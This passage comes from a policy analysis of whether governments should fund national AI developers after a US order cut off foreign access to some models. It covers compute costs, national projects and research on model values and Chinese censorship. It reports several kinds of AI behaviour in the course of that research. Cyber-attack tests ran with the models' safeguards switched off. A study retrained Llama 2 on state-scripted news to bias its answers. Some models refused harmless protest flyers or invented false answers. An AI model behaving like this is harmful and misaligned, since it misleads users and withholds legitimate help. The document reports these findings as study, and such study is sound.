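The order's effect on government spending is harder to show. The European Commission announced its main response, a technological sovereignty package, on 3 June, nine days before the order. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports that the package aims for €422 billion of investment over ten years, though the Commission had not confirmed who would pay. Only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard. The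 CNAS index of national projects stops at the end of June, too early to show any effect. Britain added £140 million in its autumn Budget, after the order, but the British fund was already running in April.

### Chokepoints and the GPS precedent

In 2019, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman offered a general explanation for such episodes in their article *Weaponized Interdependence*. Companies gain by joining the system that everyone else already uses, so global networks tend to grow around a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can cut an adversary off from the network, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or watch the traffic passing through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect. Their examples were the messaging system that banks use for international payments and the infrastructure of the internet.

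Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to frontier AI, where the hub is a handful of products and the cloud services that deliver them. The June order closed a chokepoint, and the panopticon effect corresponds to the fear of foreign access to data. The theory also predicts that coercion drives users to look for alternatives, and that repeated coercion speeds this up. The reaction in June fits that prediction, though the evidence so far consists mostly of speeches.

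Governments have already built their own alternatives to an American system in satellite navigation. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS). It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. That possibility was enough for Europe to build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou, and the alternatives together cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski think American promises are even less credible for AI, because the models belong to private companies with obligations to shareholders and creditors.

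The comparison with Galileo is good evidence that allies will pay to avoid dependence, but weaker evidence on whether a rival AI developer would be worth the money. A navigation system provides much the same service for decades if its owner replaces old satellites. A frontier AI developer has to keep spending more to hold its position, because its models fall behind within months and training costs keep rising. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020.

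Encryption shows a less expensive way for countries to get a restricted technology. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but the methods spread through academic papers and open-source software, so foreign users got the technology without a national programme in every country. Washington had largely abandoned the controls by 2000. Open-weight models could spread AI capabilities in the same way if developers keep publishing strong ones.

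### Data, defence, languages and profits

The concern about data comes mainly from the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which can oblige American suppliers to hand over data stored abroad. In November 2025 the Canadian government warned in a white paper that such foreign claims put the country's control of its data at risk. China also requires companies that store data there to give the state access. These concerns are serious for hospitals and ministries, but they depend on who runs the servers, and who trained the model makes little difference. If a Canadian company runs an open-weight model on its own machines, Washington has no American provider to compel. Concern about data is therefore a much stronger reason to support domestic cloud companies than frontier developers.

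Defence is a stronger reason. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, argued after the June order that the most capable models in drones, counter-drone systems and cybersecurity now decide who wins wars. In July, British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model in cyber tests, with leading closed models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models in six or seven. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance. Even so, a country relying on open-weight models would have been noticeably behind.

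The gap matters for only part of defenders' work. They spend much of their time sorting alerts, reviewing code and deciding which flaws to fix first, and Woodward and Rogoyski judge that much of this does not need a frontier model. Most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords.

A domestic developer also does not guarantee supply to the armed forces. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government moved to put it on a supply-chain blacklist, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided appeals court later upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude. The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic and still buy from other American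 developers. A country with a single national developer would have to accept its terms, force it to comply or buy abroad.

The cheaper option usually works for languages. Indonesia backs the Sahabat-AI models for local languages, and Spain's Alia covers Catalan, Valencian, Galician and Basque as well as other European languages. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs less than $10 million. Some governments want more than fluency, and Switzerland's Apertus, for example, is fully open so that outsiders can audit it. Auditing is a reason to train a model from scratch, but the model need not be at the frontier. Language would justify a frontier developer only if adapted models stayed much worse than the best foreign ones and foreign companies saw no profit in closing the gap.

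The economic motive is partly tax revenue and jobs, and partly owning companies that may become extremely valuable. When Kendall launched Britain's Sovereign AI unit, she said making AI would let the country "reap greater benefits" from it. She spoke at Wayve, a British company that develops AI for self-driving cars and whose backers include Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis. A company like Wayve can profit from AI without competing to train the best general-purpose model.

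Investing in frontier AI is much riskier. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round in May 2026, roughly a hundred times the British unit's original budget. Woodward and Rogoyski consider frontier laboratories commercially fragile because their borrowing far exceeds their earnings. A government that wanted only a financial return could buy shares in a successful foreign developer, though it would miss out on the jobs and most of the tax. The Tony Blair Institute, a policy think tank, expects countries to fall behind mainly by failing to use available AI. If so, spending on adoption may bring more growth than spending on a national laboratory.

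### Whether June justifies the cost

Sceptics point out that American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so a long cut-off would be expensive for them. A company is therefore unlikely to withdraw its models by choice. But this gives much less protection against a government, which does not depend on the company's sales. In June, for example, Anthropic had to stop selling the same day, although it wanted to continue.

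Chinese models are not a safe substitute. Beijing cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, but it could stop Chinese companies from publishing new ones, for instance if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Washington might also restrict Chinese models. A group representing 179 founders and companies objected after reports in July that it was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights and enough computing power to run them. This would guarantee governments a working model, but it would become outdated.

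The June order may also be a poor guide to the risk of losing access. Fortune (2026) suggests that it had less to do with foreign users than with Anthropic, which President Trump had called an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company". If the order was about one company, access to most American models may be more secure than European politicians assumed. But it would also mean that allies can lose access because of a domestic quarrel they have no part in, and that good relations with Washington would not protect them.

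A simple condition helps to separate these arguments. Building a national developer as insurance is worthwhile if

p × L × r > C

where p is the chance of a cut-off in a given year, L is the loss it would cause, r is the share of that loss a national developer would prevent, and C is the developer's yearly cost after counting its other benefits. June gave governments good reason to raise their estimate of p. The loss was modest, because the order covered two models that had been available for three days, lasted 18 days and left older and rival models in service. A ban on all American models during a war would be far more damaging, and that possibility is the best argument for paying a high C.

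Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, doubts that an all-out race is worthwhile if it closes a gap of only a few percentage points. L is indeed low when the gap between the frontier and freely available models is small. A larger gap raises L but also makes it harder for a new national developer to catch up, which lowers r.

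## Whether national programmes create frontier developers

A national developer is useful as insurance only if public money can keep it close to the frontier. No government outside the United States and China has managed this. National programmes have produced a growing number of smaller models, and many more projects that adapt or host somebody else's technology.

### What a place at the frontier costs

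Training a 2026-generation model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to estimates that Woodward and Rogoyski collected. Some of these estimates come from a consultancy and deserve less trust than Epoch AI's longer record of training costs. In Epoch's data, costs have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year since 2020, or 2.4 a year if measured from 2016. At these rates, the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

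Governments may find the growth in training costs harder to cope with than the current price, because public budgets often stay fixed for several years. A budget that covers one frontier training run today would cover about a sixth of a run in two years at the slower growth rate, and about a twelfth at the faster one.

A newcomer also needs much more money than one run costs. Epoch's method counts the run's energy and the share of the chips' working life it uses up, but the developer has to buy or rent the whole cluster. Woodward and Rogoyski treat 100,000 chips as the normal unit of frontier computing in 2026. A cluster of that size costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts. The largest clusters are several times bigger. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has about 550,000 chips, and the company says it can reach a million.

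The European Union wants to help start four or five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 chips. Together they would have slightly fewer chips than Colossus 2 has now, and several consortia would share them. European industry also pays roughly twice the American price for electricity, which adds to the cost of every training run.

The United States and China hold 90% of the computing power needed to develop and run frontier AI, according to CNAS. The figure comes from a June 2025 Epoch analysis, so it predates half the projects in the CNAS index. American companies have also kept building since then, so the share may not have changed much. The remaining 10% is spread across all other countries, so even a government with a good part of it has little compared with either leader.

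Britain's budget gives a sense of the distance. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* commits up to £2 billion to public computing by 2030, which is about $2.7 billion, or $540 million a year if the government spreads it over five years. A rough figure for one frontier developer can start from Colossus 2, at $3 billion to $5 billion for every 100,000 chips:

5.5 × $3 billion = $16.5 billion

5.5 × $5 billion = $27.5 billion

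If the equipment lasts four years, SpaceXAI uses up $4.1 billion to $6.9 billion of it a year, or eight to thirteen times the British sum. This estimate leaves out salaries, electricity and data. It is probably low even for the equipment, since Woodward and Rogoyski also put the capital cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at nearly $40 billion. The British money is spread across all the researchers and start-ups that use public machines.

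Staff account for a quarter to a half of development costs, and the trend in staffing is more favourable to national programmes. Stanford HAI finds that the United States still attracts the most top AI researchers, but that its lead is shrinking quickly. India is shifting from losing such researchers to gaining them. This could help an Indian developer considerably, but leading laboratories learn much of what they know about training by doing it at full scale, which a new team cannot do without a large cluster.

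### From-scratch, adapted and hosted models

Governments use the word "sovereign" for three different products. The first is a model trained from scratch, for which the developer chooses the data and sets every parameter. The second is a model adapted from published weights, usually foreign ones, by training them further on national text. The third is a service that runs a foreign company's technology in a data centre inside the country. The government then knows where its data is, but the supplier still owns the technology and decides when to improve it.

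CNAS tracks about 63 government-backed model projects. As of June 2026, 21 of them, about a third, train models from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. CNAS's August analysis puts the share at about 40%. Another 25 projects disclose the base model they build on, and about 17 do neither.

CNAS does not count hosted services separately, so the closest measure is foreign involvement in infrastructure and model projects. Four-fifths of the projects that disclose a foreign partner involve an American company, and about half of all projects have a known American partner. The measure is loose because a company that only sells servers counts the same as one that runs the whole service.

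Meta's Llama is the most common base, used in 14 of the 25 projects that name one. France's Mistral and Google's Gemma come next. American models make up three-fifths of the foreign bases, but Chinese models, which were rare before 2025, now appear in six countries, according to CNAS. Projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates use Alibaba's Qwen. Kazakhstan built its national model, AlemLLM, with direct help from the Chinese laboratory 01.AI.

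An adapted model can serve its users well, whatever values it inherits from its base model. But it adds very little competition, because the national team improves its Kazakh or Thai while the base model's owner determines most of its general ability.

Only the from-scratch projects could in principle grow into frontier developers, and CNAS judges that all of them lag far behind the frontier. About two-thirds of their models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Parameter counts are a crude guide to ability, and a small model can be the right choice for a narrow job. For example, the Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Switzerland's Apertus to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model does this better than one of Meta's Llama models.

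Several recent programmes aim at particular industries. In the first half of 2026, South Korea began developing a model for shipbuilding, and Taiwan began developing one for its financial sector. These industries have data that outsiders cannot get, so a national developer can do well in them without matching other developers' general-purpose models.

### How far behind the followers are

The best direct comparison comes from Multiverse Computing (2026), a Spanish firm known for compressing AI models, which has an interest in the result. On 2 September it published scores for its new Quasar 438B. The table compares them with the scores of three other models. Some figures are calculated from point differences that Multiverse gives. A dash means its announcement gives no figure.

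| Test | Claude Opus 5 | Quasar 438B | Nvidia Nemotron 3 Ultra | Mistral Medium 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks on a computer's command line) | 89.1 | 69.3 | 53.9 | 50.6 |
| Long-context reasoning (questions about long documents) | up to 76 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 65.3 |
| Intelligence Index 4.1.1 | – | 43 | 38 | 30 |

The size of the gap depends heavily on the task. Quasar is almost level with Claude Opus 5 on long documents but 20 points behind on command-line work, where a model has to carry out a chain of actions and correct its own mistakes. Mistral's Medium 3.5 is nearly 40 points behind there, though it may not be Mistral's best model, since its name suggests a larger one. Multiverse chose which results to publicise, and its index score of 43 comes from an older version of the index than Kimi K3.1 Pro's 47, so the gap between those two models may be larger than it looks.

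For South Korea's A.X K1, the amount of computation used in training gives an indication. Only 33 billion of the model's parameters are active for any one token, a design known as a mixture of experts. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2 × 10^24 operations

A.X K1's training compute is about a fiftieth of California's threshold for frontier developers and a fifth of the EU's. Good methods can make up for some of the difference, but hardly all of it. A.X K1 is also one of the larger models any national programme has produced.

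National programmes are responsible for only some of these models. A.X K1 came out of a South Korean government project. The United Arab Emirates produced the Falcon family as a national effort, and the Indian government supports Sarvam's models for Indian languages. Japan's programme funds selected domestic models as a fallback and does not aim for parity. Mistral, by contrast, grew mainly on private venture capital.

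Canada's Cohere is also private, and was founded in 2019, several years before the current wave of programmes. In 2026 it agreed to merge with Germany's Aleph Alpha in a deal that values the combined company at about $20 billion, according to Observer's *Inside Cohere’s $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026). Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl, has committed $600 million to Cohere's next funding round.

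Cohere sells models that customers can run on their own machines, and it reported a rush of enquiries from companies and governments after the June order. Governments' worries about dependence have therefore helped a follower grow, mostly by bringing it sales. Even so, the $600 million is less than a hundredth of what Anthropic raised in its May round. Nick Frosst, a Cohere co-founder, does not expect AI to reach human-like general intelligence, so the company may have little interest in joining the most expensive part of the race.

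### Lumen Sovereign

Britain has a more direct test of the premise. Cosine, a London start-up that makes coding models, is developing what it calls the country's first sovereign frontier model, Lumen Sovereign. In April 2026 the state gave Cosine 500,000 chip-hours on the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol and took an option to invest in its next funding round (Tarre, 2026, *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push*). The supercomputer cost the government £225 million, according to Mobile News' *Vodafone backs AI platform to keep government data off foreign systems*. In NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*, Cosine's chief executive, Alistair Pullen, says access to Isambard made the project possible. If Lumen Sovereign succeeds, the programme will have a strong claim to have created it.

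The allocation of 500,000 chip-hours is tiny compared with a frontier developer's resources. Ignoring differences between chips, a cluster of 100,000 chips would use that much in five hours, and Colossus 2 would use it in less than an hour.

It is also unclear how much of the model will be new. Tech.eu reported that Cosine would use its own datasets at every stage and would not adapt an existing open-source model. But Cosine's *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026) describes a plan to take a "known-good" architecture, "upcycle" it to a larger size and continue its pre-training. Upcycling normally means copying a trained model's parameters into a bigger network and training it further. The announcement does not name the starting model.

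The size of the allocation also suggests that Cosine is extending an existing model. Cosine plans a model with a trillion parameters, of which 49.2 billion would be active at a time. If its training were as efficient as the South Korean consortium's, 500,000 chip-hours would be enough to train on 1.2 trillion to 1.9 trillion tokens, compared with 10 trillion for A.X K1. That is a reasonable amount for extending an existing model, but very little for training one of that size from scratch. Both accounts could be accurate if Cosine starts from a model it trained itself. If it starts from foreign weights, Lumen Sovereign will be an unusually ambitious adapted model.

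Cosine had not released the model by late November. In June it had said the model would be ready to deploy by the end of 2026. That was generous, because its schedule at the time offered only early access for partners in the last quarter of 2026, with a commercial launch in the first quarter of 2027. In late October techUK's *Sovereign AI for Central Government* described the model as still in development. On 24 November Cosine's *The Sovereign Frontier Model* called it "planned" and gave the same dates as in June, so the dates do not show a new delay.

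Those partners include BAE Systems, HSBC, BT, Lloyds and, since July, Vodafone. They have signed memoranda of understanding to help define the model's uses and security requirements, which shows interest but normally doesn't commit them to buy. Cosine plans to spend about a third of the training time on software engineering and the rest on work such as testing cyber defences, investigating money-laundering alerts and coordinating clinical trials. A bank or a defence company might well choose a somewhat weaker model for such work if it could run the model on an isolated network. Anthropic and OpenAI would then lose some customers in regulated industries, but their general-purpose models would face little new competition.

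### Cheaper models, dearer frontier

Advocates of national developers can point to how quickly AI gets cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski cite 2024 research finding that better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, and improvements in chips add to this. By their account, a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could be reproduced for less than $10 million in 2026. A government that is willing to wait can therefore always match an earlier leading model on a modest budget.

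Thomson, a recent commercial model, may be an example. Silverman reports in *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach* that the information company Thomson Reuters and researchers at Imperial College London developed it for $40 million, and that its performance rivals that of the big foundation models. Imperial published this account of its own researchers' work, so independent tests would be more convincing. The $40 million figure would also be less impressive if the team started from an open-weight model, because somebody else would have paid for the most expensive stage.

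The frontier gets dearer while all this happens, and the two trends together determine how far behind a smaller developer will be. Let F be the cost of a frontier run today and B the smaller developer's budget for a run. Frontier costs grow by a factor g each year, and better methods cut the cost of any fixed level of performance by a factor a each year. Last year's frontier model cost less to train by a factor of g, and its price has since fallen by a factor of a. A developer with budget B can therefore afford the frontier of L years ago, where

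L = ln(F/B) / ln(g × a)

Halving every eight months gives a value of about 2.8 for *a*. With *g* between 2.4 and 3.5, each year of delay makes the target seven to ten times cheaper. A developer with a tenth of the leaders' budget would therefore be about a year behind, and one with a hundredth would be two to two and a half years behind.

A country with one hundredth of the leaders' budget can build a decent national model that is only a couple of years behind theirs. Creating a national frontier developer is much harder, because a developer has to raise its spending as fast as the leaders do just to stay the same distance behind. If its budget stays flat, it falls about another half-year behind every year.

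The formula leaves out several factors that could move the result either way. Cheaper chips would shorten the delay, and distillation can speed a follower up. Leading laboratories keep many of their methods secret, and a follower that has to rediscover them will take longer. Woodward and Rogoyski note that growth in frontier computing may be slowing because power, capital and data are becoming harder to find. Slower growth would let a fixed public budget hold its value for longer.

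A more optimistic argument dates from 2023, when a leaked Google memo claimed that the leading laboratories had "no moat", meaning no lasting advantage over competitors. The memo was right that outsiders could get close. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, came from Moonshot, a company founded that year. But Moonshot is based in China, the only country besides the United States with a large share of the world's computing power, so its success is little evidence of how a laboratory in Seoul or Madrid would fare.

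### Mostly customers, and a few followers

The richest programmes have moved closer to the frontier but still depend on the United States. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024 and has agreed a framework with Washington for a five-gigawatt campus. In return, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Saudi Arabia's state company Humain, with more than $100 billion of planned investment, has taken a similar approach. Both countries could end up with far more computing power than Britain or France, but American companies will supply the chips and American rules will influence who may use them.

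Cosine promises a model with "zero dependence on foreign infrastructure", but Isambard-AI, in Bristol, runs on Nvidia's GH200 chips. CNAS argues more generally that national data centres shift a country's exposure to another layer of American technology without removing it. That shift can still be worthwhile. Washington can cut off an online model in an afternoon, as it did in June. A ban on chip sales would leave Isambard-AI running, and Britain would feel the effect over several years as the machines aged and it could not replace them. That would give the government time to negotiate or find another supplier, but developers would fall behind rivals who get new chips every year.

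Most national programmes therefore act as customers in the AI market. They buy American chips, rent American clouds or adapt American and Chinese models, which makes the existing leaders larger. A much smaller group, including the backers of A.X K1 and Falcon, develops its own models, which are probably a year or more behind the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state outside the United States and China is credibly on the way to independent frontier capability, and nothing in the sums above contradicts this.

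The first premise of the case for national programmes is therefore false at present. Advocates can make it true by counting followers as frontier developers, but they then have to show that a follower brings the benefits they promise. They could also bet on a new method. Britain's Ineffable Intelligence, for example, would need far less of the leaders' accumulated data if its trial-and-error training worked. A government can afford a few such bets. Most of them will fail, but unlike another adapted Llama model, one success could add a real rival to the leaders.

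## What "aligned with Western values" can mean

Supporters of national programmes assume that the developers these programmes create would share Western values, but they rarely say what would make this true. There are at least three possibilities. A developer is aligned by jurisdiction if it answers to the courts and voters of a liberal democracy. It is aligned by commitment if it, or the state that funds it, has promised to follow principles such as free expression. It is aligned by behaviour if its models' answers express liberal-democratic values.

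Jurisdiction is usually easy to establish from where a company has its headquarters and staff. Commitments are public, but they mean little unless someone can enforce them. Behaviour is the hardest to establish, because researchers have to test models whose answers change with the language and wording of a question.

### Comparing models with people

Researchers began by giving models the surveys that pollsters give people. In 2023 a team at Anthropic published GlobalOpinionQA, which takes 2,556 multiple-choice questions from two international polls, the Pew Global Attitudes Survey and the World Values Survey. For each question, the team compared the probability that a model gave to each answer with the share of a country's people who chose it. The similarity between a model m and a country c is the average over all questions of

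1 − D(Pₘ, P꜀)

where Pₘ and P꜀ are the two sets of shares, and D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when they match exactly and grows as they diverge. The model's answers were closest to opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions did not reliably bring it closer to people who speak the language.

In 2024 Tao and colleagues compared the answers of five OpenAI models with survey data from more than 100 countries and territories. By default, all five models gave answers similar to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the researchers told the newer models to answer like a person from a particular country, the match improved for 71% to 81% of countries.

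These results support the common impression that American models are Western by default. However, they measure how closely models resemble public opinion, not whether they support liberal democracy. A model that matched a Western public perfectly would also reproduce that public's illiberal views.

Models answering questionnaires also tend to favour certain positions in a list of options and change their answers when the wording changes. Few people ask a chatbot to fill in a survey, so in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to ordinary use. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, such as Edward Snowden, in up to six languages, without hinting that the test was political. In a new conversation, the same model then rated how favourable its description was on a five-point scale.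 The researchers also tagged each person with the causes that person supported or opposed, to see which causes a model's descriptions favoured.

American models working in English were much more positive about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models working in Chinese were. The Chinese models were more positive about Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. This comparison combines the effects of language and origin, but Buyl and colleagues also found differences between models from different regions when they averaged over languages.

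The widest gap between regions was between the Gulf models and the rest, not between China and the West. Jais, from the United Arab Emirates, and Silma, from Saudi Arabia, gave relatively low ratings to people associated with human rights, equality and minorities. At the other end, Teuken, a German model designed to reflect European values, was unusually progressive in French and Spanish. This suggests that a developer's commitments can influence a model's behaviour, although one small model is weak evidence.

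American models also differed from each other. Google's Gemini favoured people associated with inclusion and sustainability, and xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty and central authority. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini. A government that wants a model with "American values" would therefore have to specify which values it means.

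Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, reports that the study has since been published in *npj Artificial Intelligence*. The study tested models from 2024, and its list of people leans towards Westerners. It also cannot establish whether the differences come from training data or from deliberate choices. Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) used repeated surveys instead of descriptions and also found that models from different companies and countries favour different leaders and states.

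### Democracy and autocracy

Most of this research measures whether models lean left or right, but advocates of Western-aligned AI usually care about whether a model prefers elections and civil liberties to concentrated power. Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, tested this on eight models. They asked each model 39 opinion-poll questions about the leaders of 197 countries, such as whether it approved of the leader's handling of the economy. They scored the answers from −1 (unfavourable) to +1 (favourable) and averaged the scores separately for democratic and authoritarian leaders.

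The table shows how much more favourably each model rated democratic leaders. The gaps are calculated from the study's averages.

| Model | Developer's country | Gap in English | Gap in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Beta | United States | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-235B | China | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Ministral-8B | France | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek V3 | China | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | United States | 0.15 | 0.10 |
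| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | United States | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | United States | 0.14 | 0.15 |

Every model preferred democratic leaders in both languages. In English, the two Chinese models showed a stronger preference than every American model except Grok. Grok and Claude refused many questions, which makes their scores less reliable. In Mandarin, the French model's preference almost disappeared. On this test, the language of the question often made more difference than the developer's nationality.

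A less direct test gave a similar result. The researchers asked the models to name role models of 222 nationalities, without mentioning politics. In English, 38% of the names were political figures, and 36% of those figures were authoritarian. In Mandarin, the shares rose to 45% and 42%. DeepSeek had the lowest share of authoritarians in English, and Ministral had the highest. Some models may have interpreted "role model" as "important person". A clearer definition lowered the share of authoritarians but did not remove them.

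The Chinese models may do well here because most of the questions are not politically sensitive in China. Chinese censors have little reason to care what a chatbot says about the president of Uruguay. A test that averages over the whole world can therefore miss censorship of a few subjects that matter a great deal to one government.

### Censorship in Chinese models

Chinese law openly requires this censorship. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, generative AI must uphold "core socialist values" and must not incite subversion or harm the nation's image. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before release. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that 238 services completed the filing process in 2024. The regulator also checks services after release. During a 2025 campaign,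 it reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources.

To measure the effect, Pan and Xu wrote 145 questions on Chinese politics, drawn from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and social media events that censors had suppressed. They asked each of nine models every question 100 times, in separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No model from outside China refused more than 2.8% of the time.

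The gap in refusals shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive questions, which is evidence against weaker technology as the explanation. A model's origin also mattered much more than the language of the question. If differences in Chinese training text were the main cause, switching to English should have removed most of the gap. ChatGLM, which refused least of the Chinese models, was also the only one released before the 2023 rules. Pan and Xu caution that their study is observational and cannot prove that the rules caused the censorship, but it is still the strongest evidence that jurisdiction can change a model's behaviour.

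Refusals are the easiest kind of censorship to notice. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) separates this "hard" censorship from the "soft" kind, in which a model evades the question. Some Chinese models also make things up. One answer Pan and Xu received described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. A user who had never heard of Liu would have no reason to doubt that answer.

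The US government tests AI models for state narratives through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In September 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The rates were fairly low. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with these narratives in 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

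CAISI then tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions and reported the results that December. On average, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Because the questions changed, these scores do not show that Kimi was more censored than DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI did not score state narratives in its 2026 evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, so the government figures describe an earlier generation of models.

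CAISI is not a neutral tester, since its parent department presented the DeepSeek results as a contest of "American vs. adversary AI". A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the department's leaders left the results unused for months because they could not decide what to do with them. Independent tests are therefore valuable, and they mostly agree with CAISI's results. Lin and Sadeghi (2025), in *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, found that five leading Chinese models failed to give accurate information 60% of the time when asked about false pro-Beijing claims. The evidence comparing them with Western models is weaker. The Decoder notes that NewsGuard tested Western models on only two of its ten claims, and that Meta's Llama failed once while the other nine models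 did not fail.

The effects extend beyond questions about China. CEIAS, a Central European think tank, asked Chinese models about human rights, opposition and minorities in other countries. Kimi switched to Communist Party messages in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about a quarter. *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* describes Estonian tests in which DeepSeek gave a vague answer to a question about the Russian atrocities at Bucha and added that China had always supported peace.

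### Language, wording and Western models

Researchers disagree about how much the language of a prompt matters. CAISI's Kimi scores were nearly four times higher in Chinese than in English. But *Controlling information in the age of AI*, a test of three Chinese chatbots on about 30 topics, found almost identical answers in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin. The difference may be partly due to how the testers accessed the models. A chatbot on a company's own servers can have filters that a downloaded copy lacks, and *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites research showing that Chinese models behave differently in the two settings.

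Censored information also reaches models made in the West. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* that found evidence that Chinese state-controlled media gets into training data. The researchers identified more than three million Chinese-language documents in one public dataset and concentrated on political subjects. They then trained Meta's Llama 2 further on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state. The retrained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time.

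The researchers could not retrain closed models, so they asked each model the same political questions in both languages. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 88% of the time for Claude Opus, 84% for GPT-4o and 69% for Claude Sonnet. This could happen without anyone at these companies intending it. If most Chinese text about Chinese politics has passed a censor, a model trained on it will absorb some of the censor's views.

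Safety training can have a similar effect. Osmonbekov also describes a test in which Meta's Oversight Board asked ten models, nearly all American, for criticism of governments. The models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about freer ones, although the testers were in Australia. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for protest flyers about Xi Jinping but produced all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests, so developers can evidently avoid the problem.

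The values a model expresses can also depend on the user. La Banca (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* that Brazilian researchers tested 21 models and found that every one shifted its position towards the user's own. A single score for a model's "values" therefore means little without the language, topic and kind of user it applies to.

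### Four hard cases

Jurisdiction, commitment and behaviour often point in different directions. The table sets out four cases that national programmes have raised or could raise.

| Case | Jurisdiction | Commitment | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emirati model trained on American chips | Not a liberal democracy | Export terms agreed with Washington | Gulf models tested in 2024 were the furthest from Western ones |
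| Singaporean or Thai model built on Alibaba's Qwen | Singapore or Thailand | The national programme's own aims | May inherit Chinese censorship |
| Chinese open-weight model retrained in Europe | European for the company that retrains it | That company's policies and EU law | Depends on the method of retraining |
| American model that Washington withdraws from allies | A liberal democracy, but not the users' own | The developer's policies, which the government can override | The same as before the withdrawal |

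The Emirati case shows that "Western-aligned" can easily come to mean "acceptable to Washington". A developer could comply with every US export term and still release a model whose answers flatter autocrats. Jais is old and fairly small, so newer Emirati models may behave differently, but using American chips doesn't by itself change a model's answers.

Singapore and Thailand are close partners of the United States, though neither usually counts as a liberal democracy. Insulting the king is a crime in Thailand, so a Thai model could censor criticism of him even if it inherited no Chinese censorship from Qwen. In the Oversight Board's test, Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused four of five requests for flyers criticising the king, and nearly always cited legal restrictions of this kind. A Thai developer would be subject to prosecution under that law, so it would have much stronger reasons than Google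 to make its model refuse.

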